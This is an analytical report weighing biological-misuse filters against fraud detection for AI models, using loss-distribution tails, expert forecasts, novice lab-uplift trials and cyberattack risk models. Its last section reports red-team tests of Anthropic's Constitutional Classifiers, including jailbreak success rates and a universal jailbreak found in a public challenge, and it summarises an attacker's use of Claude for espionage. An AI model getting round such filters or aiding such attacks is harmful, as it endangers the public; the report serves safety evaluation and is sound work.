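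Gaps in reporting can distort the tail of the loss distribution as well as the total. If one victim in ten complains regardless of loss size, the count is too low but the tail index is right. But victims with larger losses are plausibly more likely to complain, as Lukosiute and colleagues point out. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, the observed index is about 0.3 too low, making the tail look heavier than it is. A true index of 1.3 would then appear to be about 1.

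Ransomware shows the opposite error. The FBI's 2025 figures contain more than 3,600 ransomware complaints with total losses of only $32 million, or about $9,000 each. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the casino operator Caesars paid a $15 million ransom in 2023 and that a single law firm paid $19 million in 2026. The FBI says that its ransomware figure normally excludes lost business and repairs, and that some victims don't report a loss amount. A curve fitted to these complaints could miss most of the tail.

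### Safeguards that prevent both kinds of loss

Large and small cyber losses often begin the same way. Anterola and colleagues model an intruder's first step as a set of alternative routes, such as phishing and unpatched software, any of which is enough. If phishing works 30% of the time, unpatched software works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the intruder gets in 44% of the time. A safeguard that halves the success of phishing lowers this to 32%, so it prevents about a quarter of intrusions. Some of those intrusions might have led to very large losses, even if the developer added the safeguard to stop petty theft. The benefit is smaller if the most dangerous intruders rely less on phishing or switch to another route.

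This overlap matters most when the tail index is near the break-even point. In the earlier example, where losses range from $1,000 to $1 trillion, a filter might stop a fraction of the losses above $1 billion and none below, while a detection system stops the same fraction of the smaller losses. At a tail index of 0.9, losses above $1 billion account for 57% of expected harm, and the detection system prevents as much expected harm as the filter if it is also a quarter as effective against those large losses. At an index of 0.7, the share is 88%, and the detection system has to be 86% as effective.

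Preventing a large breach can also prevent many small frauds. Lukosiute and colleagues say that a substantial portion of fraud relies on stolen data, and that the purpose of most data breaches is to steal personal information for resale and eventual use in fraud. One theft of 100 million identities could lead to thousands of frauds over several years, and the FBI would record each as a separate small loss. Counting losses by victim will therefore give a lighter tail than grouping them by the breach that led to them, just as single events within wars have a lighter tail than whole wars.

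### Incident reports and the claim of a thickening tail

Developers' reports of misuse are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which the attacker used the company's model, Claude, to search databases, extract data and sort it by intelligence value. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the case as a sign that AI could raise the damage from each intrusion by helping the intruder find what is most valuable. Under Maillart and Sornette's explanation, that could make losses grow faster with an organisation's size. If the exponent of that growth rose from 1.3 to 1.6, the tail index would fall from 0.77 to 0.63.

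One case can't establish a rate, though. A developer can monitor only its own models, catches only some of the misuse, and chooses which cases to publish. An increase in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or greater openness. Losses from espionage are also hard to estimate, because even a victim that discovers the theft may not know what the thief took.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the broader claim that AI losses show signs of a thickening tail. Its authors, who include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, say that the upper bound of incident severity "appears to be rising". Their examples range from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. They think this is because the capabilities of AI agents are improving faster than their reliability. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has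 a commercial interest in the subject.

An appendix divides an index of incidents by an index of frontier AI use, and tests the result by leaving out one or two components at a time. Adjusting for use helps because a rise in incidents may only reflect more use. But the ratio measures the frequency of incidents rather than their severity, so it could double even as the tail grew lighter, if all the new incidents were minor. It would also rise if journalists covered AI failures more thoroughly.

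A more severe worst case doesn't prove that the tail is heavier either, because the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that enterprise spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents quadrupled too, the worst one would typically be 2.7 times as severe at a tail index of 1.4, and about 7 times as severe at 0.7, even if the distribution stayed the same. The two examples also have different units, since one is a small sum of money and the other is a death. Neither is deliberate misuse, so they provide little evidence about the attacks that the developer's safeguards would stop.

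A better test would measure what fraction of incidents above a fixed severity are at least ten times as severe as that threshold. The fraction is 1 in 25 at a tail index of 1.4 and 1 in 10 at an index of 1. With about 100 comparable incidents from each of two periods, an analyst would have a reasonable chance of detecting a change that large. The shared incident database that the report proposes could supply these incidents, as long as the rules for what counts stayed the same. The report also proposes compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, which would make the tail appear to thicken if it began partway through the data collection.

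The report's stronger argument is about concentration. Three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many customers at once. Suppose that 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the yearly total is almost always between $60 million and $140 million. If the companies are instead split equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a defect that costs each of its customers $1 million, every company's risk stays the same, and so does the expected total of $100 million a year. But in 97% of years nobody loses anything, and about once in 34 years the losses are at least $3.3 billion. A ten-year record would have about a three-in-four chance of showing no losses at all.

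## Expert forecasts and scenario models of AI-enabled attacks

The developer can roughly estimate the cost of fraud from records of past losses, but no such record exists for how many people an AI-assisted epidemic would kill. Researchers have therefore asked experts to estimate either the chance of a catastrophe or the chance of each step leading to one. Two linked studies put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at roughly 1% to 1.5% if AI gives novices expert help. The average death toll of such an epidemic remains uncertain by a factor of about 80, enough to reverse the ranking of the filter and fraud detection.

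### A lone attacker, step by step

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models one narrow threat, in which a person acting alone or with a few others makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, multiplies six quantities to get the expected deaths per year:

1. the number of people with enough education and money to try
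2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a well-equipped laboratory
3. the share of those who would also manage the practical side, such as getting materials and avoiding the police
4. the chance that such a person tries in a given year
5. the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, which is his definition of an epidemic
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic

The quality of the evidence for these quantities varies widely. Righetti could estimate the number of people fairly well by scaling up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the world. He found no public trial that tested novices' laboratory success, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. He looked at comparable crimes for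 the practical side. In one database, terrorists who tried to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded 45% of the time, but only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target.

Willingness to try is especially hard to estimate. Righetti used the rate of known plots against American presidents, about 0.1 per million people per year, as one guide, and gave biologists a higher rate than everyone else. A survey of experts and forecasters pointed to between 1 and 100 per million for biologists. He treated that as an upper bound, because some of the answers looked unreasonably high to him. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is about 20%. He gets this from a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. (The product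 is 16%, which he rounds up.)

Righetti then supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In a planning exercise, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The three-month limit matters because most attackers would give up early, so a system that helped only the most patient novices would add few attackers. He estimates that about a third of those who put in one month of work would put in three months, and only 8% would put in a full year.

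The table gives his central values without and with such a system. The last row is simply the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also manage the practical side | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
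| Capable attackers who try, per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share whom someone would catch or stop, but his model uses it as the share who succeed.)

AI raises the estimated number of capable attackers from about one every 115 years to one every 15, and the largest group shifts from biologists with doctorates (about 70% of the total without AI) to science graduates (more than 60% with AI). If each release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each quantity from a range instead of using one value, give a risk of 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it.

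In this scenario, AI makes epidemics more frequent by increasing the number of attacks about sevenfold, but the severity distribution stays the same. Righetti's second scenario, in which AI also helps attackers find new viruses, is the only part of his model where AI changes severity. The average epidemic then kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million, and the top of the range he considers rises from 10 million to 100 million.

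The model's estimate also depends heavily on whether several inputs change at once. Estimated annual deaths stay below 10,000 if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to 1 per million. If both rise, estimated annual deaths exceed 100,000. A trial that measures only laboratory success would miss most of that increase if AI also makes people more willing to try.

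### Medians and means

Righetti's main estimate is that AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. His 90% interval is 146 to 35,000 without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, using a standard American figure of $8.75 million per death.

But his figures and their captions show that 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. An expected value is a mean, which is much higher than the median when the distribution has a long upper tail. Multiplying his annual risk of 1.05% by his average of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the headline number of 14,000.

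The mean is higher still, because the annual risk is also uncertain. Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. If his result is roughly lognormal too, the developer can recover the mean from the median and the 90% interval:

σ = ln(305,000 / 1,200) / 3.29 = 1.68

Mean = 14,000 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 58,000 deaths a year

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 3.29 is the width of a 90% interval in units of σ. The same calculation gives about 8,000 expected deaths a year without AI. By this calculation, AI adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $440 billion, which is four times the headline figure. The interval isn't perfectly symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale, and centring the distribution on the midpoint of the interval instead of the median would raise the mean with AI from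 58,000 to 79,000 deaths a year.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model. Their median estimate of annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates support the model less than independent ones would, because the reviewers had first read Righetti's reasoning and estimates. Even so, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew with each stage of the model, from about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people to a factor of 1,000 for deaths.

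The lognormal shortcut fails on the specialist reviewers' pooled answers. It gives a mean of about 120,000 deaths a year without AI and 67,000 with it, which would imply that AI reduces expected deaths. The pooled interval combines one person's lower limit with another person's upper limit, so it doesn't describe any single distribution. To inform a ranking by expected harm, a study would need to calculate and report each expert's mean.

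### Two tails with the same average

Righetti took his figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic from studies of natural epidemics, including the work of Marani and colleagues. Apart from one study of influenza pandemics, most of the sources he compared imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Events deadlier than any pandemic of the past century therefore seem to account for more than half of the average death toll in these sources.

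A capped Pareto distribution from 10,000 to 8 billion deaths has a mean of 2.5 million when the tail index is about 0.63. Its tail is then slightly heavier than the one Marani and colleagues found for epidemic intensity, which has an index of 0.7. At an index of 1.4, like that of terrorist attacks, the mean would be only 35,000 deaths, and Righetti's expected toll with AI would drop from 58,000 a year to less than 1,000. At 0.5, the mean would be 8.9 million, and the expected toll would exceed 200,000 a year.

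Righetti's own distribution for deaths is lognormal, with 90% of its probability between 100,000 and 10 million. Its mean is about 2.7 million, close to that of the Pareto distribution with an index of 0.63. But epidemics that kill more than 100 million people account for only 3% of expected deaths under the lognormal, compared with 81% under the Pareto. A vaccine stockpile that reliably stopped an epidemic at 100 million deaths would therefore prevent almost none of the expected deaths under the lognormal, but most of them under the Pareto.

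Righetti warned the reviewers about this kind of error in his instructions. He asked them to imagine an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is 1.05 million deaths (the instructions give 1.4 million by mistake), and 96% of it comes from the worst outcome. Fitting a lognormal to a reasonable-looking range can miss this mean by more than a factor of two in either direction. A range from 100,000 to 1 million gives a mean of 0.4 million, while a range from 100,000 to 10 million gives 2.7 million, because the curve then includes epidemics far larger than the worst one in the example.

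### A forecast of the risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger survey that included direct questions about safeguards. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. Righetti used this survey for several of his parameters, so the two results are not independent.

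| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with a package of safeguards | 0.4% |

The package has three parts. Developers keep the weights of frontier models private so that nobody can download a model and remove its protections. They also install safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers. Finally, the major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

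The package lowers annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the figures of 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% but omits the 1.25%, so a reader who subtracts 0.4% from 1.5% would get 1.1 points and overstate the benefit by almost a third.

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts now imply an annual risk of 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

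But that reading may go too far. An expert who thinks AI is unlikely to pass a test before 2030 will take an early pass as a sign that AI is improving faster in every respect, and will raise the risk estimate for that reason too. Once a model has actually passed, the same expert might decide that the test was easier than it looked. The forecasts are also nearly impossible to check against events, because rejecting an annual risk of 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.

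### What the threshold of 100,000 deaths leaves out

The experts estimated the chance that an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, but the developer also needs to know how many deaths to expect if one does. The formula for a capped Pareto distribution gives that average for a given tail index. The next table uses a distribution that starts at 100,000 deaths and is capped at 8 billion, and multiplies the average by the 0.85 points of risk that the package removes. It then converts deaths to money at Righetti's $8.75 million each and compares the result with the $500 billion the world loses to cybercrime each year.

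| Tail index | Average deaths above the threshold | Deaths averted a year | Value | Cybercrime prevention of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 350,000 | 3,000 | $26 billion | 5% of all losses |
| 1 | 1.1 million | 9,600 | $84 billion | 17% |
| 0.7 | 6.7 million | 57,000 | $500 billion | 99% |
| 0.5 | 28 million | 240,000 | $2.1 trillion | More than four times all losses |

Every row is consistent with the same expert forecasts. At an index of 1.4, cyber safeguards that prevented a twentieth of the world's cybercrime would do as much good as the biological package. At 0.7, they would have to prevent nearly all cybercrime to match it, and at 0.5 even eliminating cybercrime would do far less good. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 80, while the experts' risk estimates with and without the package differ by a factor of only three.

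The dollar value assigned to each death affects the result less than the tail does, but it can still change the ranking. Righetti lists published values as low as $1.3 million per death, which suit a worldwide calculation better than an American figure does. At $1.3 million, the package is worth about $4 billion a year with a tail index of 1.4 and $310 billion with an index of 0.5. To match the second figure, cyber safeguards would have to prevent 62% of all cybercrime losses, which is possible in theory, but no realistic safeguards would prevent that much.

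The threshold also excludes smaller epidemics. If the same power law extends down to 10,000 deaths, an index of 1.4 puts 60% of expected deaths in epidemics that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people. If the package reduces deaths from these epidemics by the same proportion, it would avert about 7,400 deaths a year instead of 3,000. At an index of 0.5, the smaller epidemics add less than 1%. Including them therefore narrows the gap between the top and bottom rows from a factor of about 80 to about 30.

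A survey could narrow this gap with little extra effort by asking about a second threshold. If an expert gives a 1% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and a 0.3% chance of more than 10 million, the implied tail index is about 0.26. If the second answer is 0.01% instead, the index is 1. Two answers aren't enough to check whether the tail follows a power law, but they would give the developer much more information than one.

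### One developer's choice

The package requires action by every frontier developer and by the governments of the major economies, whereas the developer in the running example can buy only a filter for its own model. If that filter achieves a hundredth of the package's effect, which is a guess, it would be worth about $260 million a year at an index of 1.4 and $21 billion a year at 0.5. It might achieve much less if another company published the weights of an equally capable model, since attackers could use that model instead.

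We compare the filter with the detection system that stops a tenth of AI-related fraud. Each of the three earlier estimates of that fraud gives a break-even tail index, at which the two safeguards have the same yearly benefit.

| Estimate of AI-related fraud | Benefit of detection | Filter ranks first if the tail index is below |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | $89 million | About 6 |
| Consumer Federation of America | $630 million | 1.07 |
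| Rough world figure | $1.7 billion | 0.87 |

The filter ranks first under the lowest fraud estimate at every index found in the historical records. Under the other two estimates, its rank depends on the index. At the index for epidemics, about 0.7, the filter ranks first in every row, but at the index for terrorist attacks, 1.4, it ranks second in two of the three rows.

Several assumptions favour the filter. The expert forecasts cover accidents and state programmes as well as terrorism, and a company's filter would do little about accidents or state programmes. The calculation also starts from the scenario in which AI already lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus. If AI helps fewer people, the filter has less risk to remove. But the fraud figures are too high as well, since they include fraud committed with other companies' models. Lowering both benefits by the same proportion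 would not change the ranking. If the filter achieved a thousandth of the package's effect instead of a hundredth, it would be worth $2.1 billion at an index of 0.5 and still rank first, but at 0.7 it would be worth about $500 million and rank below the two higher fraud estimates.

### Models of cyberattacks

Modellers have more data on cyber risk because attacks are frequent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks, built for the non-profit SaferAI. The attackers range from amateurs who write phishing emails to states that disrupt infrastructure. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

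To estimate the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each factor in one of the nine risk models would change if AI systems reached a given score on two benchmarks of hacking skill. They answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other eight. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the total risk, and all four factors contributed. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

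The most relevant result for the developer is that damage per attack rose in some of the models. Murray and colleagues call one form of this "target uplift", in which AI lets attackers go after larger, richer and better-defended victims. This would make the tail heavier if the extra damage came mainly from the biggest attacks. But Murray and colleagues also found more attempts and more attackers, and these increases do not make the tail heavier if they are equal at every severity. The nine models together do not show which effect is larger.

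The developer also cannot estimate a tail index from the models' output. Murray and colleagues express risk as expected damage per year, and use simulation to combine the experts' ranges into a distribution around it. That distribution describes how unsure the experts are about the average, and gives little information about how much damage varies from one attack to the next. A thousand thefts of $1 million each year and a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $100 billion blackout both have an expected damage of $1 billion a year, but a developer would want different safeguards against them.

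The language models that stood in for experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but for quantities such as damage they predicted less uplift and were more confident. Their greater confidence matters because narrower uncertainty lowers the mean of a skewed distribution even when the median stays the same. For a lognormal, the mean is 3.1 times the median when σ is 1.5 but only 1.6 times when σ is 1. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could find where they disagree.

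Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold for cyber capability based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Developers would have to add safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had completed it. In 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

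A small improvement at each step can produce such a jump, because the chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances at each step. A 32-step attack succeeds 19% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and 52% of the time if each step succeeds 98% of the time. Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 3% to 56%, which is why Anterola and colleagues want the number of trials fixed in advance.

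They say this threshold would stand even if their dollar estimates of expected harm changed, because it marks the point at which models go from never completing an attack to sometimes completing one. It is therefore a good way to detect a change in capability, but it doesn't help a developer decide between cyber and biological safeguards.

They set no threshold for biology because they found the evidence too thin. For cybercrime, they can multiply an observed baseline by an estimated increase, but biological attacks have no comparable baseline. A developer who acts only on quantified risks would therefore favour cyber safeguards because cybercrime is easier to measure, regardless of which threat is larger.

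Righetti's model suggests that rough estimates of biological harm can still be useful. The low end of his interval with AI is 1,200 deaths a year, or about $10 billion in harm. That is about ten times the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as their benchmark for cyber harm. Righetti's interval may be too narrow, since it rests largely on one person's judgment. But even a very wide interval can be compared with a fixed benchmark if the whole interval falls on one side of it.

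### Average severity and the chance of catastrophe

Most forecasts cover one kind of attack, so threats are hard to compare across studies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a single panel of 272 experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method over three rounds in late 2025, with experts answering anonymously, reading each other's reasons and then revising their answers. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

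If nobody adds new safeguards, the five risks with the highest average severity are AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Fraud is not among these five. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

Risks can rank differently by average severity than by chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie on average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The 95% intervals (16.9–26.4% and 12.0–21.6%) overlap, so the panel's evidence for this difference is limited.

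The list also changes when the experts assume that governments and companies adopt practical safeguards. Five risks then still have a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competition and false information, which were in the top five by average severity without new safeguards, are not among them. The change may come partly from the safeguards and partly from measuring the chance of catastrophe instead of average severity.

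Averaging the five levels hides the tail because each level covers far more harm than the one below. A "substantial" outcome, level 3, means up to 99 casualties, and a "severe" one, level 4, up to 1 million deaths. Suppose one risk has equal chances of a substantial outcome and a severe outcome with 10,000 deaths, while another has equal chances of a level 2 outcome and a catastrophe, level 5. Both have an average score of 3.5, but the expected toll is about 5,000 deaths for the first and at least 500,000 for the second. A developer who wants to minimise expected deaths should pay more attention to the chance of catastrophe than to the average score.

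Even the chance of catastrophe is hard to interpret, because the scale puts 1 million deaths and $100 billion in losses at the same level of harm. That implies $100,000 per death, whereas Righetti uses $8.75 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to about 11,400 deaths. If the experts counted losses accumulated over five years, a 4% rise in cybercrime would count as a catastrophe even without a single large attack. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and that some experts may have focused on whichever type was easiest to quantify.

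The panel's category of weapons and cyberattacks makes this worse for the developer, since it covers both biological weapons and malware. Even with safeguards in place, the panel gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years. The highest annual risk the biosecurity experts gave for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 1.5%, or about 7% over five years. For more than 1 million deaths, the five-year risk would be about 2% at a tail index of 0.5 and 0.3% at 1.4. Epidemics alone can't explain the panel's figure unless its members were much more pessimistic than the biosecurity experts. The rest could come from financial losses, other weapons, or harms such as the collapse of democratic institutions, which the scale also counts.

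The panel's probabilities also look high when combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the combined chance is lower, but few of the overlaps are strong enough to bring it down to 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages. To choose between a biological filter and fraud detection, the developer would need separate estimates for weapons and cyberattacks, which share one category.

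## Experiments on AI assistance and on safeguards

The forecasts of AI-assisted attacks depend heavily on how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success and how much a safeguard lowers it. Researchers can measure both directly, and have done so in experiments, mostly in biology and chemistry. These experiments can't measure how many people an attack would kill, so the developer can't get the tail index from them. But they give some indication of how much of the harm a filter could prevent and what drawbacks it would have.

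### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of AI assistance, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone, without teaching or instructions, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

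The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. That difference is well within chance, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

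Other results are weak evidence of a benefit. In the AI group 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42 at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 at the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

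The trial is more informative about large effects. Righetti, who co-authored it, assumes in his scenario that an AI system raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points. A standard calculation from the trial's nine successes gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices less than his scenario assumes, although his scenario involves science graduates working with an influenza virus for three months.

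Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, but there are reasons to expect a larger effect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The DNA task began with choosing the right pieces from a list, which is done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If better advice had led all 60 to the right pieces and a workable method, and 41% had still succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at the hands-on work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer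 make several of these mistakes.

AI already helps much more with work that needs no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). But high scores on such tasks predict laboratory success poorly. The AI group in the laboratory trial had access to o3, an OpenAI model that had already matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

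Laboratory skill is only one factor in Righetti's model, and the trial left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high.

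### What a wide interval does to the ranking

A filter on an AI model can prevent only the harm the model adds. If AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by R, even a perfect filter prevents at most 1 − 1/R of them. This limit is 30% when R is 1.42, 62% when R is 2.62, and zero when R is 1 or below. In Righetti's scenario, where AI makes attacks seven times as frequent, the limit is 86%.

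The tail determines whether the width of the interval matters. Suppose that without AI there would be one successful attack a decade, and that the trial's estimate for a typical task applies to whole attacks. The alternative safeguard again saves 50 lives a year. The table uses the running example, with a minimum of 1 death and a cap of 100 million.

| Tail index | Deaths a year without AI | Deaths AI adds at 0.74, 1.42 and 2.62 times | Uplift at which a perfect filter saves 50 lives a year |
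|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.35 | −0.09, 0.15, 0.6 | About 140 |
| 1 | 1.8 | −0.5, 0.8, 3 | About 28 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | −260, 420, 1,620 | 1.05 |

At an index of 1.4, the whole interval covers less than one death a year. The filter ranks second wherever in the interval the truth lies, and a better trial would be a waste of money as far as this choice is concerned. At 0.5, the same interval runs from 260 fewer deaths to 1,620 more, and the break-even uplift of 1.05 lies inside it. (An uplift below 1 means that bad advice from AI makes attackers fail more often, so a filter that protected them from it would do harm.)

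If the developer had to choose today, the width would not matter, because the expected harm is the average uplift times the average harm, as long as the two are independent. At an index of 0.5, that puts the filter first. The width matters for deciding whether to pay for another trial, because at 0.5 a more precise estimate could reverse the ranking. To have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 1.42 from a starting rate of 6.6%, that trial would need about 1,500 people in each group, twenty times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

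Most of the uncertainty would remain even after a perfect trial, because the uplift interval spans a factor of 3.5, while mean deaths per attack differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 between tail indices of 1.4 and 0.5.

### Tests of filters against weapons requests

Anthropic's filter is the best documented of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of AI classifiers. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, in which a probe that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger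 classifier that checks the question and answer together.

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 improved version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Over 3,000 hours by 183 active testers | About 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks | About 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Result | Nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions | 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded, against 86% without the classifiers | One serious weakness found |
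| Refusals | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

The best numbers in the first two columns belong to different systems. One version withstood thousands of hours of people trying to break it, but it refused almost half of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. The usable version was tested against automated attacks, all on chemical weapons. People then tested a system of this kind in a week-long public challenge, again on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post on the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and four obtained answers to all eight questions. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field.

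Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the successor's refusal rate, measured from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison puts the older design at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Testers found one serious weakness in the successor in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in the older design in 695,000. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The successor is probably more robust, but one discovery is too little evidence to show by how much.

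The tester who found the one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts needed 30 hours. A serious weakness here is a method that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Most people would not find the method in 30 hours, but someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory could spend that long looking for it. One weakness in 198,000 attempts therefore does not mean that only one attacker in 198,000 would get past the filter.

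The clearest improvement is in cost. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the 2025 filter would add $237 million to that and its successor about $10 million. In the earlier comparison, one developer's filter was worth roughly $260 million a year at a tail index of 1.4 and $21 billion at 0.5. Either filter would be worth buying at 0.5, but at 1.4 the older one would cost almost as much as it was worth, while the newer one would cost far less. Cheaper filters therefore matter most to a developer who thinks the tail is light.

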